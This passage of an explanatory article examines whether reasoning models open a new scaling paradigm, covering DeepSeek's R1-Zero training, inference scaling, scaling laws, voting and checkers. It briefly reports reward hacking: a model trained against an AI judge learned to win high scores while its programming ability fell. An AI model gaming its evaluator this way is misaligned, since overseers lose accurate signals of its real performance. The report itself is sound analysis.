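# Is scaling the reasoning of language models a new paradigm, and is it superintelligence?

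## How reasoning models work and what is claimed for them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers and has been trained by trial and error to use that working well. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. Such models are much better than their predecessors at mathematics, programming and science, but people disagree about what the improvement means. Many researchers think the industry has found another way to turn computing power into ability, besides the older method of training on ever more text, and has barely begun to use it. Others think the improvement is a one-off gain that is running out. Some company leaders say the world has entered the singularity, a period in which AI improves AI so fast that people can no longer predict what comes next.

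### Pre-training and chains of thought

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and traditionally largest is **pre-training**. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and trains the model to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right tokens slightly more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which has published far more about its methods than its American rivals, pre-trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens.

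The result is a **base model**. It has learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of mathematics, because all of these help it predict the next token. But it only continues text, so after an exam question it may produce a solution, four more exam questions, or a forum comment about the exam. Its solutions tend to look like the ones people publish, which contain no dead ends. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) points out that worked answers by humans often leave out the reflection and checking that went into them.

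A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do very little if it must answer immediately. Writing intermediate steps first, known as a **chain of thought**, gives it more computation and a place to keep partial results, since it reads what it has already written as it continues. By 2022 researchers had found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question made models noticeably better at hard problems. But a model trained only to continue text has had little training in noticing its own mistakes, and an early mistake usually goes uncorrected.

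### What reinforcement learning adds

Models practise reasoning through **reinforcement learning** (RL). The model attempts tasks, and the training program makes rewarded attempts more likely in future. For chatbots, the reward often comes from people's opinions of the answers. For reasoning, developers prefer a **verifiable reward**, which comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer matches the known one or whether a program passes its tests.

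DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero shows the procedure at its barest. The team took the base model of DeepSeek-V3 and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. For each problem the model wrote 16 separate attempts. A simple program rewarded correct final answers, and also rewarded the model for putting its working in the designated place. It did not look at what the working contained. The training algorithm then scored each attempt against the others in its group:

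$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ (the "advantage") determines how much the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of that attempt. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The method needs problems that the model can already solve occasionally, because if all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about getting the answer right.

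DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each, making about 5.3 million attempts in all. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nobody had asked for longer answers. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

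The team presents this as self-evolution, and much of it probably is. But "wait" becomes very common only after step 8,000, and at about step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum length of an answer, which it says produced a jump in both length and accuracy. Some of the late change may just be due to the higher limit.

A **reasoning model** is a language model that has been through this kind of training at some scale. The training depends on a reliable way to check the model's answers. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed account of the same work, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that they have no equally reliable check for tasks such as writing. When they used a second model to judge helpfulness, longer training taught their model to produce answers the judge scored highly, so its reward kept rising while its programming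 scores fell.

### One problem, with and without the training

DeepSeek's own example is a competition problem. For $a > 1$, find the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$$

The obvious start is to square both sides, rearrange, and square again. That gives

$$x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$$

The equation has no $x^3$ term, so by a standard rule its four roots add up to zero. But squaring an equation can bring in roots that do not solve the original, and 0 is the wrong answer here. A base model might still write "The sum is 0", because it writes the sort of solution that usually follows such a question, and this one is short, uses a real theorem and looks like the last line of many textbook answers.

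A half-trained version of R1-Zero reached the same fourth-degree equation. Then it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", went back to the original equation and began again step by step. The published trace stops soon afterwards, but the remaining algebra is short. The equation factors as

$$(x^2 + x + 1 - a)(x^2 - x - a) = 0$$

A square root cannot be negative, so $x \ge 0$, and for the same reason $a - x^2 \ge 0$. Any root of the right-hand factor has $a - x^2 = -x$, which breaks one condition or the other. The left-hand factor has one root that satisfies both:

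$$x = \frac{\sqrt{4a-3} - 1}{2}$$

That is the only solution, so it is also the sum. (With $a = 3$ it gives $x = 1$, and indeed $\sqrt{3 - \sqrt{4}} = 1$.)

The famous "aha moment" is somewhat less impressive than its reputation suggests. DeepSeek chose the example, and right after the "aha" the model squares both sides again, exactly as before. The published lines contain no new idea. The model has learned to go back over its work, which gives it another chance to detect that some of the roots are false. Attempts that did this presumably reached the right answer more often, so training made the habit more common.

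### Paying for training and paying for answers

A developer pays for training once but pays for **inference compute**, the computation a model uses to answer a question, every time the model answers. Reasoning models raised both costs. **RL scaling** means using more compute for reinforcement learning to get a better model, and **inference scaling** means using more compute on each answer to get a better answer.

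R1-Zero's extra training was cheap. It used 512 chips for about 198 hours, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the compute at 3.75% of that used for pre-training.

Users notice the difference in the answers. DeepSeek compared its finished reasoning model, R1, with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, on problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 tokens per problem and solved 24.7%, while R1 wrote 8,793 and solved 61.8%. Because these are different models from different companies, the gap can't be attributed to length alone. DeepSeek also had GPT-4o answer each problem 16 times and took the most common answer. This used more tokens in total than R1 but barely improved GPT-4o's score, so extra text helps much more when a model has learned to build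 on it.

Charts of these gains nearly always have a logarithmic horizontal axis, which is easy to misread. On an ordinary axis, each step to the right adds the same amount of spending. On a logarithmic one, each step multiplies it, usually by ten. A straight line on such a chart means that every tenfold increase in spending buys the same number of points:

$$\text{score} = c + k \log_{10}(\text{compute})$$

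Suppose a hypothetical model scores 40% at $1 per problem and 50% at $10. If each tenfold increase in spending keeps adding ten points, it will score 60% at $100 and 70% at $1,000. Raising the score from 40% to 50% costs an extra $9 per problem, while raising it from 60% to 70% costs an extra $900.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), complains that such charts make poor returns look like healthy progress. Readers are used to charts like those of Moore's law, where the vertical axis is logarithmic and a straight line means exponential growth. The complaint is a fair warning about reading the charts but a weaker argument against reasoning models, since pre-training gave returns of much the same shape, as the research institute Epoch AI notes, and the industry did very well out of it. Ord also worries that a company cannot spread the cost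 of inference scaling over many users, because each use incurs it again.

### From o1 to the models of 2026

OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* on September 12, 2024. On that year's AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o had solved 12%. o1 also outscored experts with PhDs on a benchmark of physics, chemistry and biology questions, though OpenAI said this did not make it more capable than a PhD "in all respects". Two charts, one for RL scaling and one for inference scaling, showed accuracy rising in a fairly straight line against the logarithm of compute. The announcement did not describe the method or put numbers on the compute axes, and OpenAI hid the model's raw chains of thought from users.

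Outsiders were already working on something similar. *Tulu 3* (2024), a fully open project published that November, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a small final stage of training on roughly 10,000 problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on this stage of training, treats it as a precursor of the reasoning models. There was still no open recipe for a model as good as o1.

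In January 2025, DeepSeek published the training procedure for R1 and let anyone download the model. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.2% for the full version of o1. It improved on R1-Zero, which tended to mix English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. To fix this and make the model useful outside mathematics and code, DeepSeek added thousands of example conversations, a reward for sticking to one language, and further rounds of training on general tasks. DeepSeek's paper also reports that the same reinforcement learning did little for its smaller base models, which began repeating themselves as their answers got longer.

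Reasoning models now work for much longer than the first ones did. According to *RL for LLMs*, lecture slides by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and current systems, with extra software to organise the work, for days or weeks. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a 2026 model that combines heavy pre-training with reinforcement learning, reports that the model helped to prove a new theorem, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The previous record was 240.

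### Three claims that people run together

Soon after o1 came out, ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a puzzle benchmark for AI, asked whether the model was "a new paradigm towards AGI" and whether it would scale up. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth and competence of a human mind.) This combines several questions, as does much of the later argument, so it helps to separate three claims.

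- **Reasoning is a new way to scale.** More reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought turn compute into ability, predictably and over a wide range of spending. Brown calls reasoning models "a new dimension for scaling".
- **It is still early.** Most of the gains from this method lie ahead. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said so in January 2025.
- **It is not superintelligence, or not yet.** Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every domain of intellectual work.

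A person can hold any one of these claims while rejecting the rest. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord agrees that the industry has been scaling something new since late 2024, but he is unimpressed by the gains for the money spent. When o3 was only months old, Epoch AI expected rapid gains in the short run but doubted that companies could scale up reasoning training by many more factors of ten. Someone could also coherently think that reinforcement learning is not a new way to scale, because it only brings out abilities the model gained in pre-training, but that plenty of those abilities remain to be brought out.

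The claim about superintelligence concerns how capable the systems are, whereas the other two concern how they improve and for how long. Someone could believe that the new method has a decade of growth left and that today's systems are nowhere near superintelligent. Someone else could believe that the method is nearly exhausted but has already produced superintelligence.

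## What would make reasoning a new scaling paradigm

"Scaling paradigm" can mean a method that predictably turns more of some input into more capability, and keeps doing so as that input grows many times over. People in the industry also use "paradigm" more loosely, for almost any useful new method. The stricter standard comes from pre-training, where researchers had measured the returns from scaling almost three years before ChatGPT came out.

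### What the pre-training laws established

Their measure was **loss**, which is a number for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the data or the compute. For compute, the curve was

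$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where $C$ is the compute and $C_c$ a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. So each tenfold increase cuts the loss by 11%, and a millionfold increase halves it. Those are poor returns, but they held over eight successive tenfold increases in compute, and a developer could rely on them when planning a large purchase of chips.

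The network's design hardly mattered. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected loss. Loss also fell on text unlike the training text, such as books and Wikipedia, though it stayed higher there by a roughly constant amount.

Kaplan's team got some of the details wrong. They advised developers to put most of a growing budget into larger models and relatively little into more data. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. To test this, they built Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Other groups have since replicated the equal-growth rule, according to *Chinchilla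 Scaling* (2024), although the best ratio of data to parameters depends on the quality of the data.

A scaling law, then, is a curve fitted to experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual general form:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, $\alpha$ sets how fast $L$ approaches that floor as compute grows, and $A$ is a constant. The slope can differ between ranges of compute, so a line that holds for two tenfold increases may not hold for the next four.

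### Four tests

This history suggests four tests for anything that people propose as a new scaling paradigm.

1. It has a distinct input, which developers can keep increasing.
2. Its returns are predictable over several tenfold increases.
3. It buys gains that the old input could not buy at a similar cost.
4. Those gains extend well beyond a few kinds of task.

Diminishing returns do not disqualify a candidate, or pre-training would fail too.

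Reasoning offers two inputs, RL compute and inference compute, that are both distinct from pre-training. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that letting a model write a chain of thought does not lower its loss either, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

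Predictability is harder to establish. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (2026), Patel remarks that reinforcement learning has no publicly known scaling law. (Khatri and colleagues had in fact published a fitted formula a few months earlier.) Amodei replies that Anthropic sees scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training on "a wide variety of RL tasks", as it did with pre-training. Such a trend would be evidence of predictability, but he gives no curves.

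### A paradigm or a one-off multiplier

Most improvements in AI methods do not open a new way to scale, however useful they are. A better training algorithm or a cleaner set of documents lets a developer reach the same loss with less compute. In the general formula, it multiplies $C$ by a constant $m$:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,(mC)^{-\alpha}$$

If $m$ is 10, the developer gets a one-time gain equal to that from a budget ten times larger. On a logarithmic chart, the curve shifts left by a factor of ten and keeps its shape. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han measured these multipliers in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) by training small models with the public datasets and recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data was worth a factor of 12 and better model design a factor of 3.7. A developer who already uses the 2025 dataset can't get another factor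 of 12 by using it again, so the next multiplier has to come from new ideas.

Let $R$ be the developer's spending on reasoning. Reasoning is a new scaling paradigm if $m(R)$ keeps rising as $R$ grows tenfold and then tenfold again. If $m(R)$ jumps to 10 and stays there, reasoning gave a one-time improvement. You can't tell these cases apart from a single before-and-after comparison, however big the jump.

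The best-known estimate of the jump comes from *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI (2025), who estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve from estimated training compute to benchmark score for a family of models. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the compute of the model without reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute to match o1. Across benchmarks and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with 10 in the middle. The extra training for reasoning had probably added less than 20% to the compute.

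The gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, can also be split between training and longer thinking, because its long thinking can be switched on or off. The two contributed about equally. Since their effects multiply, a total gain of 10 times would mean a factor of about 3 from each. This split is rough. Even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 wrote two or three times as much as its predecessor, so part of the gain attributed to training also comes from longer text.

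Ho and Berg call these estimates highly uncertain. Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain which base model o3 was trained from, and the Claude comparison assumes that 3.7 Sonnet differs from 3.5 Sonnet only in its reasoning training. Still, versions of Claude with larger thinking budgets tended to have larger multipliers, which is a first sign that $m$ rises with $R$.

OpenAI also ran something close to a direct test of whether the old input could have bought the same gain. It gave GPT-4.5 about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, and it built o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning. Kaplan sets the models' pre-training losses beside their scores on a broad capability index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists the figures:

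| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly better than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o without predicting text any better. This is good evidence that reasoning passes the third test, although o1 and o3 also cost more per answer. For very large multipliers, the old input may not have been available at any price. Ho and Berg note that there isn't enough text to pre-train a model many orders of magnitude beyond the largest of 2025.

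### Prompts, human ratings and board games

The tests should give sensible results on older methods. The prompt "Let's think step by step" often helps, but Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI observe in *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) that chain-of-thought methods are usually either on or off. A user has no good way to ask for ten times as much reasoning. The prompt therefore gives a one-off gain, whereas reinforcement learning let developers keep increasing the length of the reasoning. There were partial exceptions before o1, such as Tree of Thoughts, a method in which software searches over many partial chains of thought. Its accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of steps searched.

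Training on human preferences fails to qualify as a scaling paradigm for a different reason. A company can scale it by buying more ratings and training on them for longer, and it affects nearly every conversation the model has. But the model can learn to please whatever judges its answers without doing better work, as the one trained by Guo and colleagues did. A company therefore can't plan to scale this training a thousandfold, because the model may start getting worse before then.

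Game-playing programs are the hardest case because they do so well on everything except breadth. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns a game by playing itself and searches ahead before each move. They played hundreds of millions of matches on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points of Elo, the rating system used in chess. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by 7, and results on small boards predicted results on larger ones. Searching further during play also improved performance, and *Broken Neural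 Scaling Laws* (2022) could accurately extrapolate the curve relating search to performance.

So Hex had two inputs with predictable returns years before o1. It's less clear how far this extends to other games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) fitted similar laws to Connect Four and Pentago, but the famous Go and chess programs fell well below the predicted curve. A program that plays perfect Hex also can't do anything else. Ord recalls in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that DeepMind hoped its Atari player would carry skills from one game to the next, but found that training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

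Ord suspects that reasoning training has a milder version of the same weakness, making models much better at the subjects companies train on but little better at others. Some evidence supports this. Ho and Berg found improvement on about 90% of the benchmarks they checked, but hardly any on a test of creative writing or a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI later found that progress had sped up on measures dominated by mathematics and programming, but not on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Benchmarks also tend to favour reasoning models, because most consist of questions with checkable answers.

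Amodei replies that pre-training was once narrow too. In the interview with Patel, he recalls that early language models trained on small, uniform collections of text (fan fiction, in one case) generalised badly, and that models generalised well only when OpenAI trained them on a broad sample of the internet. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better too as companies extend it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. The analogy is reasonable, but the internet already existed, whereas companies have to build most of their practice tasks by hand.

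### How much training a longer answer can replace

If extra thinking could replace extra training at a fixed rate, with exactly the same effect, it would be another way to get the same gains rather than a new paradigm. Jones measured this rate in the board game Hex. A program with ten times more training could play equally well with about 15 times less search, until there was no search left to remove.

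Villalobos and Atkinson repeated the experiment and found that the rate depends on how good the player is. A weak player needed about 40 times more search to make up for ten times less training. Near perfect play the bargain reversed, and about 13 times more search could replace 40 times the training. They also studied several techniques for language and image models, and arrived at these rough rates:

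| Kind of task | Extra compute per answer | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, unless they need specific facts or very particular skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap automatic checks, where many attempts can run at once | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

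The last row is the least certain, because it extends a fitted curve over twice the range of the data, and on an easier set of mathematics problems extra attempts eventually stopped helping. For most tasks, the two researchers expected the exchange to stop working after two or three tenfold steps. They wrote a year before o1 and had too little data to include chains of thought in the calculation, so their limits may not apply to models trained to think at length.

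In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord cites both works for the claim that matching 100 times more training takes about 1,000 times more inference. That is the top of Villalobos and Atkinson's range for reasoning tasks, while Jones's rate gives only $15 \times 15 = 225$. Ord then argues that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does, which means squaring the number. He concludes that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. Squaring Jones's figure instead gives an increase of about 50,000 times.

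Whether longer thinking is cheaper than more training depends mostly on how many questions the model will answer. Villalobos and Atkinson put the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and each token it processes at about $3 \times 10^{11}$. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes $3 \times 10^{14}$. Suppose the developer wants the improvement that ten times the training compute would bring:

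- Training ten times as much costs an extra $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, once.
- Spending 100 times as much on each answer, the expensive end of the range in the first row, costs an extra $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP every time.

Thinking for longer is cheaper than training a bigger model for about the first 90 million answers, ignoring the bigger model's higher cost per token. Someone with one important theorem to prove should therefore pay for the thinking. But a chatbot with 300 million users who each ask one question a day would pass that number in under eight hours.

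### Did pre-training stall?

Ord says reasoning kept the industry going "even after pre-training scaling had stalled". OpenAI multiplied its pre-training compute by about a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. It increased it another tenfold for GPT-4.5, which it soon retired. GPT-5 then used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The old trend would have put GPT-5 at about $10^{27}$ FLOP. On this account, companies switched from scaling pre-training to scaling reasoning.

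"Stalled" could mean that companies stopped multiplying the compute, that base models stopped getting better, or that better base models stopped being worth the money.

The base models behind OpenAI's flagship products nearly stopped improving for a while. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 in 2023, and o3 had 0.902 in 2025. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept the same base model through o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and got 18 months of progress from later stages of training alone. That shows how much reinforcement learning can do without a better base model. But Kourabi and Patel attribute the pause to OpenAI's problems with pre-training, and say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains from scaling up pre-training.

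The pause is over. In February 2026 Amodei said pre-training was "continuing to give us gains". In April OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which The Next Web described as its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5. In November *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the losses of OpenAI's base models back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to these losses and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's curve, which is also falling. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a sharp drop for an unreleased model from November.

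Ord's claim is more plausible if it is about compute. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, says, as 机器之心 also reports, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, including ones that advanced the frontier. That is less than ten times the roughly $10^{25}$ FLOP that Ord gives for pre-training models in o3's generation, and far below the old pace of a hundredfold increase per generation. Much of Anthropic's recent progress in pre-training has probably come from improvements that get more out of the same compute, such as better data, and relatively little from size.

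The evidence on whether better base models are worth the money is mixed. GPT-4.5 disappointed people despite its 10 extra points, but Pachocki says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI's recent models have also had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so those results aren't due to pre-training alone.

Reinforcement learning is hard to separate from pre-training because it starts from a pre-trained model and can only reward what that model sometimes gets right. Pachocki goes further and describes the industry's other methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pre-training.

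Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), estimates how much progress would remain if base models stopped improving. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed pre-training loss rose 52% as fast as capability at the open frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If reasoning had replaced pre-training, the figure should be close to 100%. Reasoning looks more like an extension of pre-training that supplies about half of the progress. That half includes better methods as well as greater spending, however, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

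## What a model gains from thinking for longer

A model can spend more compute on an answer in three main ways. It can write one longer chain of thought. It can make many separate attempts, with a vote or a checker to choose among them. Several copies can also work together for hours or days, running programs and keeping notes. The improvement per dollar differs a lot between these methods, and all of them stop helping at some point.

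### One longer chain of thought

The best-known measurement is the inference chart that OpenAI published with o1. By Ord's reading, accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest rose from about 20% to about 80% as the compute per answer grew 100 times. A factor of 100 is two tenfold increases, so each one bought about 30 points:

$$\text{score} \approx 20 + 30\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)$$

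Here $C$ is the compute per answer and $C_0$ is the smallest amount on the chart. Each doubling bought about 9 points.

The line has to bend, because at this rate the score would pass 100% after less than another fivefold increase in compute. Odds avoid this problem because they have no upper limit. A score of 20% means one right answer for every four wrong ones, and 80% means four right answers for every wrong one. The odds improved by a factor of 16 over the whole chart, or 4 for each tenfold increase in compute. If they kept improving at that rate, the next tenfold increase would take o1 from 80% to 94%, and the one after that to 98.5%.

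Ord finds about the same slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of the AIME, and for several OpenAI models on a set of visual puzzles. He says it is common on tests that need a lot of reasoning, though some models level off below 80% or climb more slowly. (The companion chart for reinforcement learning is only half as steep.)

A longer chain of thought helps most when a problem splits into steps and the model can notice and fix its own mistakes. It can't supply a fact the model never learned. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

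Models can also think for too long. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested two open models with 32 billion parameters each, one from DeepSeek's R1 family and one called s1, on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They made each model think for a set number of tokens, from 500 to 16,000 in steps of 500. If a model began to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. At the limit, they cut it off and made it answer.

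| Tokens of thinking | R1 model | s1 model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Doubling the R1 model's reasoning from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens added 8.7 points to its accuracy, and doubling it again added 7.3. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 added only 1.1, and accuracy peaked between those two lengths. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mostly to the model revising correct answers. On one counting problem, it had the right answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens, but by 8,000 it had changed the answer to 198 after reasoning that it might have overcounted. The best length also depended on difficulty. On a broader set of competition problems, it was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest and 7,500 for the hardest.

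The flattening is convincing, but the decline is much less so. With 60 problems and one fixed answer to each, accuracy can only move in steps of 1.7 points, so the R1 model's fall of 0.9 points amounts to about half a problem. The team also counted the answers that changed between right and wrong, and by those counts the R1 model lost 18 more right answers than it gained between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. That would be a drop of 30 points on a 60-problem test, yet the reported accuracy rises slightly over the same range, so at least one set of numbers must be wrong.

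Adding "Wait" may itself hint to the model that its answer is wrong, which could distort the results. The team also found lower accuracy in chains that the R1 model had made long without any forcing. But models write the most on problems they find hard, so this is weak evidence that the extra length caused the errors. Niu and colleagues cite a separate study in which accuracy also rose and then fell as chains got longer. Overthinking is probably real, at least in small models like these, but the 12,000-token figure is not a reliable guide to the much stronger models of late 2026.

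### Many attempts and a way to choose

A model that answers the same question twice will usually write two different chains of thought, and one may succeed where the other fails. A user can therefore ask many times and take the most common answer. OpenAI did this with o1 on the 2024 AIME, where a single attempt scored 74% and a vote among 64 attempts scored 83%. The gain is useful but small for 64 times the compute. Voting improved the odds of a right answer by a factor of 1.7, while the same increase in compute would improve them by a factor of about 12 at the slope of the inference chart.

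On PhD-level science questions, voting over 64 attempts scored 78.0%, barely above the 77.3% average for single attempts. On the biology questions, voting did slightly worse than a single attempt.

Suppose a model attempts a question many times and the most common answer wins the vote. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being right and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, a large enough vote will almost always be right. But if 40% of the attempts give the same wrong answer, a large vote will almost always be wrong, even though a single attempt is still right 30% of the time. Adding votes only makes the model's most likely answer more certain to win. The model's score on a test with both kinds of question can therefore rise with the first few votes and then fall, and Niu and colleagues report that researchers have seen this happen.

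A reliable checker removes the problem, because then one right answer among thousands is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%. This makes repeated attempts useful when successes can be identified automatically, as with formal proofs, where a proof checker rejects every mistake, and programs that come with thorough tests.

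Most questions have no such checker, and even a slightly unreliable one can accept more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also 2% of the wrong ones. If the same model makes 10,000 attempts, the checker will accept about 100 right answers and 198 wrong ones. An accepted answer picked at random will be right about a third of the time, and a million attempts would not improve that. A checker that ranks the answers may do better for a while, but the more answers there are, the more likely it is that the checker's particular weaknesses will lead it to rank a wrong one first.

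OpenAI encountered this problem at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It entered a version of o1 with extra programming training, under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs and chose which 50 to submit using the public tests, tests it had written itself and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 when the submissions were chosen at random. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and used the contest's grader to identify the good ones, the score rose to 362, enough for a gold medal. The system was apparently held back by its inability to identify the best programs it had written.

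One clear advantage of separate attempts is that they can run at the same time. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a vote among separate attempts with a single long chain on 500 mathematics problems. The long chain needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy, but the vote could reach it up to 1.6 times faster.

### Matching the method to the problem

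A month before o1 came out, Snell, Lee and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between revising one answer and making fresh attempts (*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, 2024). They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition mathematics problems, sorted into five levels of difficulty by how often the model already solved them.

On easy problems, using the whole compute budget to revise one answer repeatedly worked best, because the first attempt was usually close and only needed repairs. Harder problems did better with a mixture of revisions and fresh starts, because a model that has chosen the wrong approach gains little from revising it. Choosing the method to suit the difficulty matched the results of the usual approach (many attempts and a learned checker) with as little as a quarter of the compute. This figure excludes the compute used to estimate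 difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem.

The team then compared the small model, with extra thinking, to a model about 14 times larger that answered straight away. To make the comparison fair, it gave both the same total compute for training and use. The larger model costs more to train and more to run, so the smaller one can spend what it saves on thinking. If the larger model has $M$ times the parameters, the smaller one can multiply its compute per answer by

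$$M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

where $R$ is the number of tokens that the model writes over its working life, divided by the number it saw in pre-training. With $M = 14$, the three values of $R$ that the team tried work out as follows:

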